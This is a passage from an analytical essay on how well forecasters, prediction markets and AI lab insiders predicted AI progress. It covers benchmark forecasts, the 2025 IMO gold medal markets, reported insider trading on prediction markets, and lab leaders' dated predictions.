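| MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures seem to be the probabilities that participants gave to a result at least as good, or as early, as the one that occurred. If so, a calibrated forecaster's figures would average 50% over many questions, but could average much less by luck over only four. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.1% chance of averaging as low as the superforecasters did, and about a 4% chance of averaging as low as the experts did.

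The questions were not independent, since better language models raise scores on all of them. In the extreme case where a single cause decided all four, the chances would be nearer 10% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. The experts' record could then be bad luck, which is a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' record, though four related questions are too few to be sure.

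The participants underrated AI but not climate technology. Green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50, and the experts had expected $3.50.

The institute also compared participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. On average, individual participants beat neither. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend. This comparison covers all 38 questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, so it does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results. An assumption of no change would have failed on them.

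### What an insider could have corrected in 2022

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, midway through the tournament, but participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, more than four months before the model's release. We therefore can't compare their forecasts before and after the disclosure, but we can still ask how much knowing about GPT-4 would have improved them.

MMLU is the clearest case, because anyone who knew in October 2022 that GPT-4 had scored 86.4% would have had a minimum for their 2024 forecast. One participant later wrote that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result many months before the public.

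Yet some outsiders expected a score like GPT-4's without knowing about the model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, compared different groups' benchmark forecasts. Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. In July 2022, before OpenAI had finished GPT-4, Steinhardt registered a forecast for June 2023. GPT-4's score of 86.4% fell at the 66th percentile of that forecast, so it was somewhat higher than Steinhardt expected but not very surprising.

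Paid forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, did much worse with the same public information. In the summer of 2022, their median forecast for MMLU a year later was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out before the forecasts closed that combining two models that were already public would have given 74.2%. GPT-4 raised the actual result to 86.4%, but secrecy about it does not explain why the forecast was below 74.2%.

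The MATH forecasts suggest even more strongly that the information forecasters lacked was public. In the summer of 2022, Google published Minerva, which raised the best score from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be below 55%. Many had probably not noticed Minerva, which came out close to the deadline for those first forecasts. They later raised their forecasts. The AI experts did not make the same mistake, perhaps because they had seen the result in time.

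Knowing about GPT-4 would have helped less on MATH. By June 2023 the best qualifying score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with extra training. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was already higher, at 80%. They misjudged what would happen after GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff did not know in October 2022 either.

Early access to GPT-4 would probably have helped with forecasting QuALITY, since a tester could have run the questions through it. It would have helped little with the Olympiad, though a participant who had seen GPT-4 might reasonably have put the chance of a gold-level result above 2.3%. The methods behind the gold-level model came together only in early 2025, so no private document in 2022 could have contained them.

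Of the four inaccurate forecasts, inside knowledge would have corrected the one for MMLU, probably improved the one for QuALITY, and made little difference to those for MATH and the Olympiad. Forecasters also missed or discounted published evidence on MMLU and MATH.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that teams also discussed the argument that AI had recently progressed faster than people predicted. One participant cited Steinhardt's finding that forecasters a year earlier had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, when the actual result was 50.3%. Others replied that such arguments gave too much weight to the recent past. Superforecasters still gave the eventual MATH result less than a one in ten chance.

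Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. If missing facts had caused most of their disagreement, months of exchanging facts should have reduced it. The study's finding concerns the participants' views on threats to humanity more than their benchmark forecasts, but it suggests that people can share the same evidence and keep very different opinions about AI.

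The institute also surveyed participants between November 2022 and February 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The wording of the questions had changed, so the results are not a useful before-and-after comparison. In the tournament, superforecasters gave about a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In the later survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely. Their forecasts became more cautious despite ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the new definition mattered more than any news.

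### Biological risk in 2025

Outsiders can also be wrong about what existing models can do even when no company has hidden it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" during 2025, which it did. According to Epoch AI, many had doubted that models could help people without biology expertise as much as they turned out to.

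The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger study of the same issue with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

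The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that both experts and generalist forecasters expected these abilities to emerge in 2030 at the earliest. But the institute tested models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that some models already had some of these abilities by the time it published the study in 2025.

The experts lacked a test result that outside researchers could obtain themselves, so company secrecy is a poor explanation for their error. Models may have crossed some of the thresholds only after the experts answered, in which case the experts misjudged the pace of progress rather than the state of the technology at the time. Even so, they were wrong by about five years on a question about their own field.

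The study avoids one problem with the o3 comparison because the same experts estimated the risk with and without the new abilities, and so stated in advance how much the news should change their estimates. By their own figures, learning that models had all the abilities should raise their estimate fivefold, and learning that models had only some of them would justify a smaller rise. They might not actually update by that much, since people may react differently to a real event than to a hypothetical one.

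Later the institute did observe how people reacted to unpublished results. In August 2025 Active Site approached it about a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's practical laboratory skills. The institute asked superforecasters and experts to predict the outcome, then gave them the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

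The unpublished information was reassuring in this case, so anyone who had assumed that secrets always mean greater danger would have adjusted their forecast in the wrong direction. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, though the trial results may not have been the only reason, because they had also seen one another's forecasts.

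## Prediction markets and traders with inside knowledge

A survey records what people expected on the day they answered, while a prediction market's daily prices can show how expectations moved in the weeks before a company announced a result. Company staff can trade too, and if they do, the price may already reflect some of their private information.

### How a price becomes a probability

Fortune gives the example of a $15 bet on the prediction market Kalshi that pays $100 if an event with 15% odds happens. Each share therefore costs 15 cents and pays either $1 or nothing. Someone who thinks the true chance is 25% expects to gain 10 cents per share, so they buy, which raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% sells. The price settles where the two sides balance, which makes it a rough average of the traders' probabilities.

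Traders with more money count for more in that average. If every trader stakes the amount that would make their money grow fastest in the long run, the price works out as:

price = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here w is a trader's money and b is the probability the trader assigns to the event. Suppose traders with $90,000 in total think the event has a 26% chance of happening, and an insider with $10,000 knows that it will happen. The price is then 33%. If the insider also has $90,000, the price is 63%.

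In a small market, a single buyer can move the price much further for a while, because few other traders are watching. Suppose people are offering 1,000 shares at each of 30, 40, 50 and 60 cents. An insider who buys all 4,000 pays $1,800 and later collects $4,000. After the purchase, the lowest remaining offer is above 60 cents. Other traders may conclude that the buyer knows something and raise their estimates, or they may decide that the buyer is wrong and sell until the price falls back.

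### One gold medal, three sets of rules

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad solve six problems worth seven points each over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, as Willison recalled. By early 2025 people could bet in at least three places on whether an AI would win gold that year. The rules below come from Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* and Struct, a website that shows trades on Polymarket.

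| Market | What counted | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold | A gold-level score on the 2025 problems, under contestants' time limits and without the internet, in reliable publications by 20 August | Play money |
| Polymarket | A gold medal by the end of 2025, if the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize, two outside competitions for AI, demonstrated it | About $1 million traded |
| Kalshi | A gold medal before 2026, if the IMO Grand Challenge committee and the trading firm XTX Markets verified it | About $88,000 traded |

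These differences greatly affected the price. One Manifold user noticed that the real-money markets were near 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another guessed that the real-money bets were about open-source AI. On Polymarket, "Yes" last traded at a tenth of a cent, although two companies had reported gold-level scores in July. An OpenAI employee who knew the score in advance and bought "Yes" there would have lost the money.

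Manifold's rules came closest to the question most people had in mind, because they allowed any AI system, released or not. The price fell as more people traded, from 77% with 52 traders to 69% with 142, 52% with 216 and 44% with 294. According to one forecaster, the odds were about 50% a week before the announcement and had dropped to about 26% by the time it came.

Traders allowed for models they had not seen. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* covered only models that a company had released or described before the contest, and its price was 12%. The price for any AI system was 44%, which implies that traders placed nearly three quarters of the chance of gold on unpublished models. That fraction is rough, because only nine people had traded on the narrower question and the two prices may be weeks apart. Traders were right that a gold medal, if one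 came, would probably come from an unpublished model. A similar question about publicly accessible models, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved to "no" on 29 July.

### The week the price halved

Released models did badly on the 2025 problems. MathArena, which tests models on new contest problems, found that the best of these models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned 13 of 42 points, or about 31%.

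On 19 July OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the team's description, reproduced in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools, and solved five of the six problems. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree. Two days later Google announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. The contest's own coordinators had graded its proofs.

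The price roughly halved in a week when two companies were producing gold-level solutions. The same forecaster attributed the fall to the lack of news that anyone was trying. But the companies had a reason to keep quiet. Harmonic, an AI company with its own entry, said the Olympiad's board had asked participants to hold their results until 28 July. Demis Hassabis said Google had waited out of respect for the board's request, though the board later let it publish early. OpenAI was not taking part officially and announced its result after the closing ceremony.

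If companies have agreed to say nothing, silence is equally likely whether or not one of them has succeeded, so it should not move the odds. A fall from 50% to 26% means that traders treated the week's evidence as nearly three times as likely if no AI was going to win as if one was. The released models' weak scores were part of that evidence and deserved some weight. The silence deserved very little, and Manifold's rules already left a month for results to come in. Traders who did not know about the board's request lacked private information about publicity, not about how good the models were.

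Partial inside information could have misled outsiders further. Noam Brown said that about two months before the contest, the organisers invited OpenAI to enter a version in which models write proofs in formal code, and that OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language. Someone who had heard only that OpenAI declined would probably have concluded that it was not trying for gold.

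### What the team knew

In Alex Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked him when a model would win Olympiad gold, and Wei thought 2025 was really unlikely. The team told Sequoia Capital that the final push for the contest lasted only a couple of months. Wei and Brown worked on it with one other researcher, Sheryl Hsu, and used training and computing systems that other staff had built.

Epoch AI had pointed out before the Olympiad that reinforcement learning relied heavily on problems with short answers, whereas Olympiad graders require complete proofs. Outsiders therefore knew about this limitation of language models, and a few people at OpenAI knew that it was starting to ease.

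Even so, Hsu recalled that a month or two before the contest the team was not especially optimistic and the model still had to improve quite a bit. Wei thought they had a strong chance of gold but not "a lock", because a lot depended on which problems came up. The models were weaker at hard combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, which tends to need a leap of insight. The team spent a lot of computing power on the sixth problem, which was of this kind, and the model answered that it had no solution to give.

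When Brown's colleague put OpenAI's chance of gold below one in three, Manifold's traders probably put the chance of gold at about 50%, but their bets could also win if Google succeeded. The two estimates may therefore have agreed almost exactly. If OpenAI and Google each had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one would win gold was 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

This and Brown's remark that the result surprised many researchers at OpenAI are hard to reconcile with the idea of a large secret that insiders were sure of.

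### How surprising the score was

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was mostly a matter of which problems the organisers chose. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the AI systems solved had ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth had a 50. Since 2000, only one other contest had had as many as five problems rated 25 or below. Solving those five required little that AI systems had not already done:

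- Google's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40, though it was specialised for mathematics and wrote formal proofs.
- In May 2025 Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's US national olympiad.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the 25-rated problem in one of four attempts and came close on both of the 15s.

MathArena's result for Gemini 2.5 Pro already depended on scaffolding. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions, judged them against each other in a knockout tournament and submitted the winner. Epoch AI also cited a UCLA professor who got gold-level performance from the same released model with a different scaffold and no extra training. He did this after the problems and the gold medals were public, so it is weaker evidence of what anyone could have done beforehand. But it suggests that gold-level performance was easier to get from the released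 model than its 31% score implied.

Epoch AI credited the new models with reliability. They had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Reliability was the important part for forecasters because traders were betting on a score under contest conditions, not on whether a model could ever solve such problems.

Public scores on proofs had also been climbing fast. In late March, Manifold's traders were discussing a finding that leading models scored under 5% on the US olympiad, which is similar in difficulty. In early April Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and in May Google reported 49% for Deep Think. From April to May the odds of earning a point rose almost threefold, from 25:75 to 49:51. Another rise of that size by mid-July would give about 73%, or 31 of 42 points, four short of the gold threshold. A careful outsider could therefore reasonably have thought gold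 slightly less likely than not. This trend rests on two scores from different models, but the resulting estimate is close to Manifold's price before the final week. Google published the 49% score without releasing that version of the model, so a forecaster who looked only at released products would have missed it.

Nobody could have known how easy five of the problems would be. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems. If the 2025 contest had had two, the same models might have solved only four problems and scored 28 points, which would have missed gold in 2024. Epoch AI had called medals "a fickle metric" before the contest because medal thresholds depend on how human contestants do.

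The market price of 26% in the last few days before 19 July was far too low because outsiders did not know that both companies had gold-level proofs. Secrecy explains much less about forecasts made in May or June. An outsider who had known about the team's progress on proofs might have raised a forecast of 50% to about 60%, but the team itself did not know whether it would succeed. Most of the remaining surprise came from things nobody knew yet, and some of it was luck.

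Secrecy explains nothing about the older forecasts, because no company was hiding a gold-level method when they were made. A long-running public forecast put the median date for an AI gold medal at 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. In early 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed to a bet on gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, both well above the 2.3% that superforecasters gave in that year's tournament.

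### Trading on company secrets

OpenAI's staff do not appear to have used the Olympiad market to profit from the result, but some people have bet on companies' secrets. Prediction-market companies have courted insiders, arguing that their bets provide a "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for misusing confidential information. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Its policy bans staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets.

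The same report described 77 suspicious positions on events such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, spread across 60 wallets, the cryptocurrency accounts people trade from. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) gave two of the examples. Shortly before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of more than $309,000. Another wallet made over $16,000 by betting on Sam Altman's return as chief executive.

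These wallets are suspicious only because of their timing and success, and nobody has publicly tied them to OpenAI's staff. Singling out successful bets also catches lucky ones. If 200 new wallets bet on a launch date and a quarter win by chance, 50 will look well informed. Thirteen new wallets with that much money on one launch are harder to explain by chance, but their owners could have acted on rumours or press leaks rather than confidential documents.

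In the best-documented case, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, an account called AlphaRaccoon risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 on Polymarket questions whose answers were in Google's internal data, and made about $1.2 million. The charges carry a combined maximum of 50 years in prison.

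The secret was Google's list of the year's most popular searches, which was unrelated to AI. The US commodities regulator brought a civil case over the same trades, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the bets was that the singer d4vd would be the most-searched person of 2025, placed when traders put the chance near zero. Google put the engineer on leave and said, in a statement carried by Fortune (2026), that he had used a tool available to all its employees to see marketing material. If so, thousands of people could have looked up the answer while the market price stayed close to zero, so such a price is weak evidence that nobody knows better.

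Spagnuolo asked the court on 2 September to dismiss the charges. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) summarises the motion, which does not flatly deny that he used internal information. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not financial contracts, that US law does not reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. If the court agrees, staff abroad could still lose their jobs but would have less to fear from US prosecutors, so more inside information might reach prices.

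### Why the bets concern dates

The reported trades concerned launch dates, Altman's job and search rankings, and none concerned a training method. A market needs a question with a deadline and a public answer, and "will OpenAI release GPT-5 by Friday?" has both. A researcher who knew in November 2023 that OpenAI's reasoning method worked would have needed a market on, say, the best AIME score at the end of 2024. Even if one had existed, the researcher would have tied up money for a year without knowing how quickly the method would improve.

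Traders can also win little money on such questions. Polymarket's question about an Olympiad gold in 2026 had 99 traders and about $1,600 of liquidity, the money available to trade against, when Struct recorded "Yes" at 82 cents. Someone certain of the outcome who managed to spend $1,000 at that price would have gained about $220 and risked a well-paid job. The question also had the same rules as the 2025 one, under which two gold-level results did not count.

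Prices for launch dates may therefore include some inside information, while prices for benchmark scores probably include almost none. If outside traders with a combined $1 million thought there was a 20% chance of a browser launch that week, and the 13 wallets' $309,000 came from people who were certain, the weighted-average formula would put the price at 39%. A researcher who treated 39% as the outsiders' forecast would overestimate how much they knew.

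### Reading the information gap from a price

Suppose m is the market price before an event that later happens, and i is the probability that a well-informed insider would give on the same day. The market's miss then splits in two, much as the early survey respondents' error on FrontierMath did:

1 − m = (i − m) + (1 − i)

Private information explains the gap between the market's probability, m, and the insider's, i. The remaining gap between i and 1 surprised the insider too. On 18 July 2025, m was about 0.26 and i was close to 1 for anyone who had seen the graded proofs, so nearly all of the 74-point miss was due to private information. In May, m was about 0.5, and an insider's probability that any lab would win gold was probably not much higher, so nearly all of the miss came from what nobody knew.

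The price history gives only m. Two markets with the same prices and the same jump on announcement day could have very different information gaps, and telling them apart requires a dated forecast from an insider. For the Olympiad, such forecasts exist because Brown and Wei happened to talk about their expectations, which both were recalling after they had won.

A single market cannot show whether outsiders' prices are generally too low, but there are enough markets on launch dates for a better test. If their prices regularly rise in the days before companies announce a release, information is leaking into them, and the size of the rise is a lower limit on what insiders knew. No comparable set of markets exists for training methods, which companies keep secret the longest.

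## How well people inside the labs forecast

Lab staff have private information, so their forecasts are another way to measure how much that information helps forecasting. If secrecy caused most of the underprediction, AI progress should rarely have surprised the staff, and the dates they publicly predicted should have been more accurate than outsiders' dates. Labs' secrets are mostly about unannounced progress, so staff should also have expected faster progress than other experts did.

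OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss well from much smaller models, but it was forecasting its own training run from its own data. Staff found it much harder to predict how the public would respond to a product, what a rival would release or when AI would take over a kind of work.

### The guesses before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its staff guessed in an internal chat poll how many people would use it. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, and colleagues called one suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), described a betting pool on the first week's users in which the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days, at least 20 times the typical guess in the poll.

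The staff had some private evidence. They had given a prototype to about 50 friends and family members, and roughly a tenth of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, spent 12 to 16 hours a day on it. The team later took this as an early sign that people would keep using it. But a test on 50 people gave them little basis for predicting how many strangers would hear of a product and try it, and the other evidence was discouraging. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no interest, and Meta had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, after it produced false research.

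Inside knowledge may even have lowered the guesses. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August, and some staff wanted to delay the chatbot and build it on the better model. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, recalled that the released version "couldn't even do arithmetic". Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said in an interview (excerpted in Willison 2025) that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising the models can be to everyone else. John Schulman, the co-founder who pushed for an early launch, had expected ChatGPT to gain a following but not to become so popular with the general public.

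Staff missed the number of users by a factor of 20, but that was an error about the public's behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how well they predict benchmark scores. They could still have forecast scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, very well, because GPT-4 already existed.

### A rival's model

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and it surprised staff at American labs as well. The evidence for this is thin, since Buck and Anders mention the surprise in only one sentence and cite no forecasts from before the release.

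At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei played down the surprise over DeepSeek's model. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and called the model "literally just another data point" on that curve. Someone who knew the curve could have predicted that a company would soon build such a model cheaply. Amodei did think it significant that the company was Chinese, because until recently only three to five companies, all American, had been able to build frontier models.

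Anthropic's chief executive gave this explanation after the event, so it doesn't show what he would have forecast in November 2024. He was also an outsider to DeepSeek. Most benchmark questions ask for the best score by any company, and an employee has private information about only one company.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In the same appearance, on 10 March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (between June and September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

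He didn't say whose code he meant. The forecast was plainly wrong for the whole software industry, so Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months after the forecast, tested the reading most favourable to him, code at his own company. Its author, who had talked to Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and nearer 50% across the company, counting only code that staff had merged into shared projects. Including scripts that someone runs once and throws away would bring the share closer to 90%, but people don't usually count those when they discuss how much code an engineer has written.

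Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Journalists reported the first remark. A month or so earlier, he had put the share of Anthropic's code written by AI at "70, 80, 90%", a range too wide to test the forecast. He could have asked for the exact figure at any time, so a lack of information can't explain why he was vague.

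A Redwood Research essay also compared Amodei's forecast with the author's own expectation that it would fail. The author estimated that Amodei had put about a 65% chance on reaching 90% within six months, and so 35% on what happened. The author guessed that their own forecast was better by "a little over 1 bit", where one bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability. That implies the author gave it about 75% (log₂(0.75/0.35) ≈ 1.1). The author reconstructed both probabilities afterwards, but someone outside Anthropic with good contacts still seems to have judged the company's near future better than its chief executive did.

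AI's share of Anthropic's code did later pass 90%. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code and that he had not edited any of his own by hand for more than two months (Fortune, 2026). His remark needs some caution, because Redwood Research judged a similar claim by an Anthropic employee the previous autumn to be false. The more reliable figure comes from a securities filing. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

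If Cherny was right, Amodei's forecast came true at Anthropic at most about five months late. If the share passed 90% only in September 2026, the forecast was a year late. He expected the change too soon, whereas most outsiders' errors about AI were underestimates.

AI's share of code was also a poor guide to the pace of research. According to the same filing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But in August Anthropic estimated that AI was making its research less than twice as fast overall. Redwood Research had warned that AI makes it easy to write code of little value, which raises AI's share of code without raising useful output nearly as much.

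### Deadlines that lab leaders set

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) listed predictions by lab leaders to compare them with an expert panel's forecasts. The table includes the predictions from that list that have a usable deadline, plus four from other public statements: the forecast about code, Amodei's prediction of January 2026 and OpenAI's two goals.

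| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human, "increasingly likely" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | January 2029, the end of Donald Trump's term | Open |
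| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, then reached at Anthropic by September 2026 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", which matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% | 2026 to 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Something that could reasonably be called AGI | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early part | Open |
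| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has an AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own judgement |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI has a fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most or all of software engineers' work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open |

Only three of the ten deadlines have passed, too few to estimate how well calibrated the leaders are. Musk's prediction clearly failed. Near the end of 2025, the best model could complete only about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours.

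On 29 September 2026, a day before the deadline, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached the research intern goal. A company target like this is easier to hit than a forecast about the world, because OpenAI decided how much effort to put into it and what would count as an intern. When Altman set the goal, he said the company might fail completely. A forecaster could still have learned something from the goal in October 2025, since a company rarely announces a date for something its researchers think is hopeless.

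Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI has at most a few months left to come true. Parts of it look much better than they did when the company made it. It covered mathematics, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. But it also covered most other disciplines, including biology and engineering. Amodei has compared AI of this kind to a country of geniuses in a data centre. A company that had it in-house would presumably be doing research much more than twice as fast, and neither Anthropic nor METR has estimated a speed-up of more than twofold.

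In October 2025 Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would not revise this forecast during 2026 even if it was going wrong. Anthropic has a commercial reason to insist that the forecast was basically right, and it also needs the public to believe what it says about risk.

The list over-represents bold statements. Murphy and colleagues chose these predictions to show how aggressive lab leaders' claims are, and journalists are more likely to repeat "AGI in two years" than "I don't know". Lab leaders' private forecasts could be more cautious.

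### Industry staff in a panel of experts

Murphy and colleagues organised a panel, LEAP, that asks several groups the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared. The Forecasting Research Institute began it in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 people in the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

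The four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts. The researchers compared all six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Industry staff were in 204 of the comparisons, so even if all 32 differences involved them, they would have differed from another group only about 16% of the time.

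Murphy and colleagues concluded that this casts doubt on the popular idea that AI companies' employees expect faster progress than other experts. It also counts against the idea that private information makes a large difference to forecasts, since employees who knew of important hidden advances should have given noticeably higher forecasts than economists.

The comparison can't reliably detect a small difference, though, and it includes few people from frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry staff worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia mainly makes chips. If those 20 had all forecast a score 30 points higher than the other 56 did, the industry average would have risen by only 8 points. With 76 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. With 20 lab staff and 60 superforecasters,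 the gap would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

Lab staff were also less likely to take part. They made up 18% of the people on the institute's original invitation list but only 8% of those who responded to the first survey. Weighting the answers can correct for this smaller share, but not for the possibility that employees with the most sensitive knowledge declined to answer, as one participant in the 2022 tournament did on the MMLU question. LEAP pays prizes for accuracy, so an employee who used company secrets to answer could be breaking a rule like OpenAI's ban on using such secrets for personal gain.

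Lab leaders' views were much further from the panel's than the panel's groups were from one another. For 2030, the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance to "slow" progress, with few improvements on the AI of 2025. If the leaders' optimism came mostly from private evidence, employees who had seen part of that evidence would be expected to share some of the optimism. However, leaders see more than their staff, and 20 people from five companies may not include anyone who worked on the most promising projects.

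Superforecasters differed somewhat more from the experts. Their answers were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' on 69% of the forecasts, but they predicted less progress on 26% and more on 4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate over all 38 questions whose answers were known, although the experts did better on AI.

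### Where the whole panel was too low

Some of LEAP's questions already have answers, and the panel was sometimes badly wrong. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and 60% by 2040. About a year after the survey, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these seven famous mathematical problems.

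A quarter of the experts had given 50% or more for 2030, so people could reach the optimistic view from public information. No lab is known to have had a model in 2025 that could contribute to such a proof, so secrecy is an unlikely reason for the miss. Amodei's prediction of Nobel-level AI by 2027 was a better guide on this question than the panel's median, although he did not mention the Millennium problems and Murphy and colleagues were unsure what his prediction implied for those problems.

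Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI's staff presumably had the model while the survey was open, so private information would have helped a great deal on this question.

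The score is less dramatic than it sounds because the set contained only 15 hard problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article. The 33% was five correct answers, and the experts' 14% was about two. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one problem. The reader noted that together they had solved three different problems, which was a public sign that the next model might well solve more than two.

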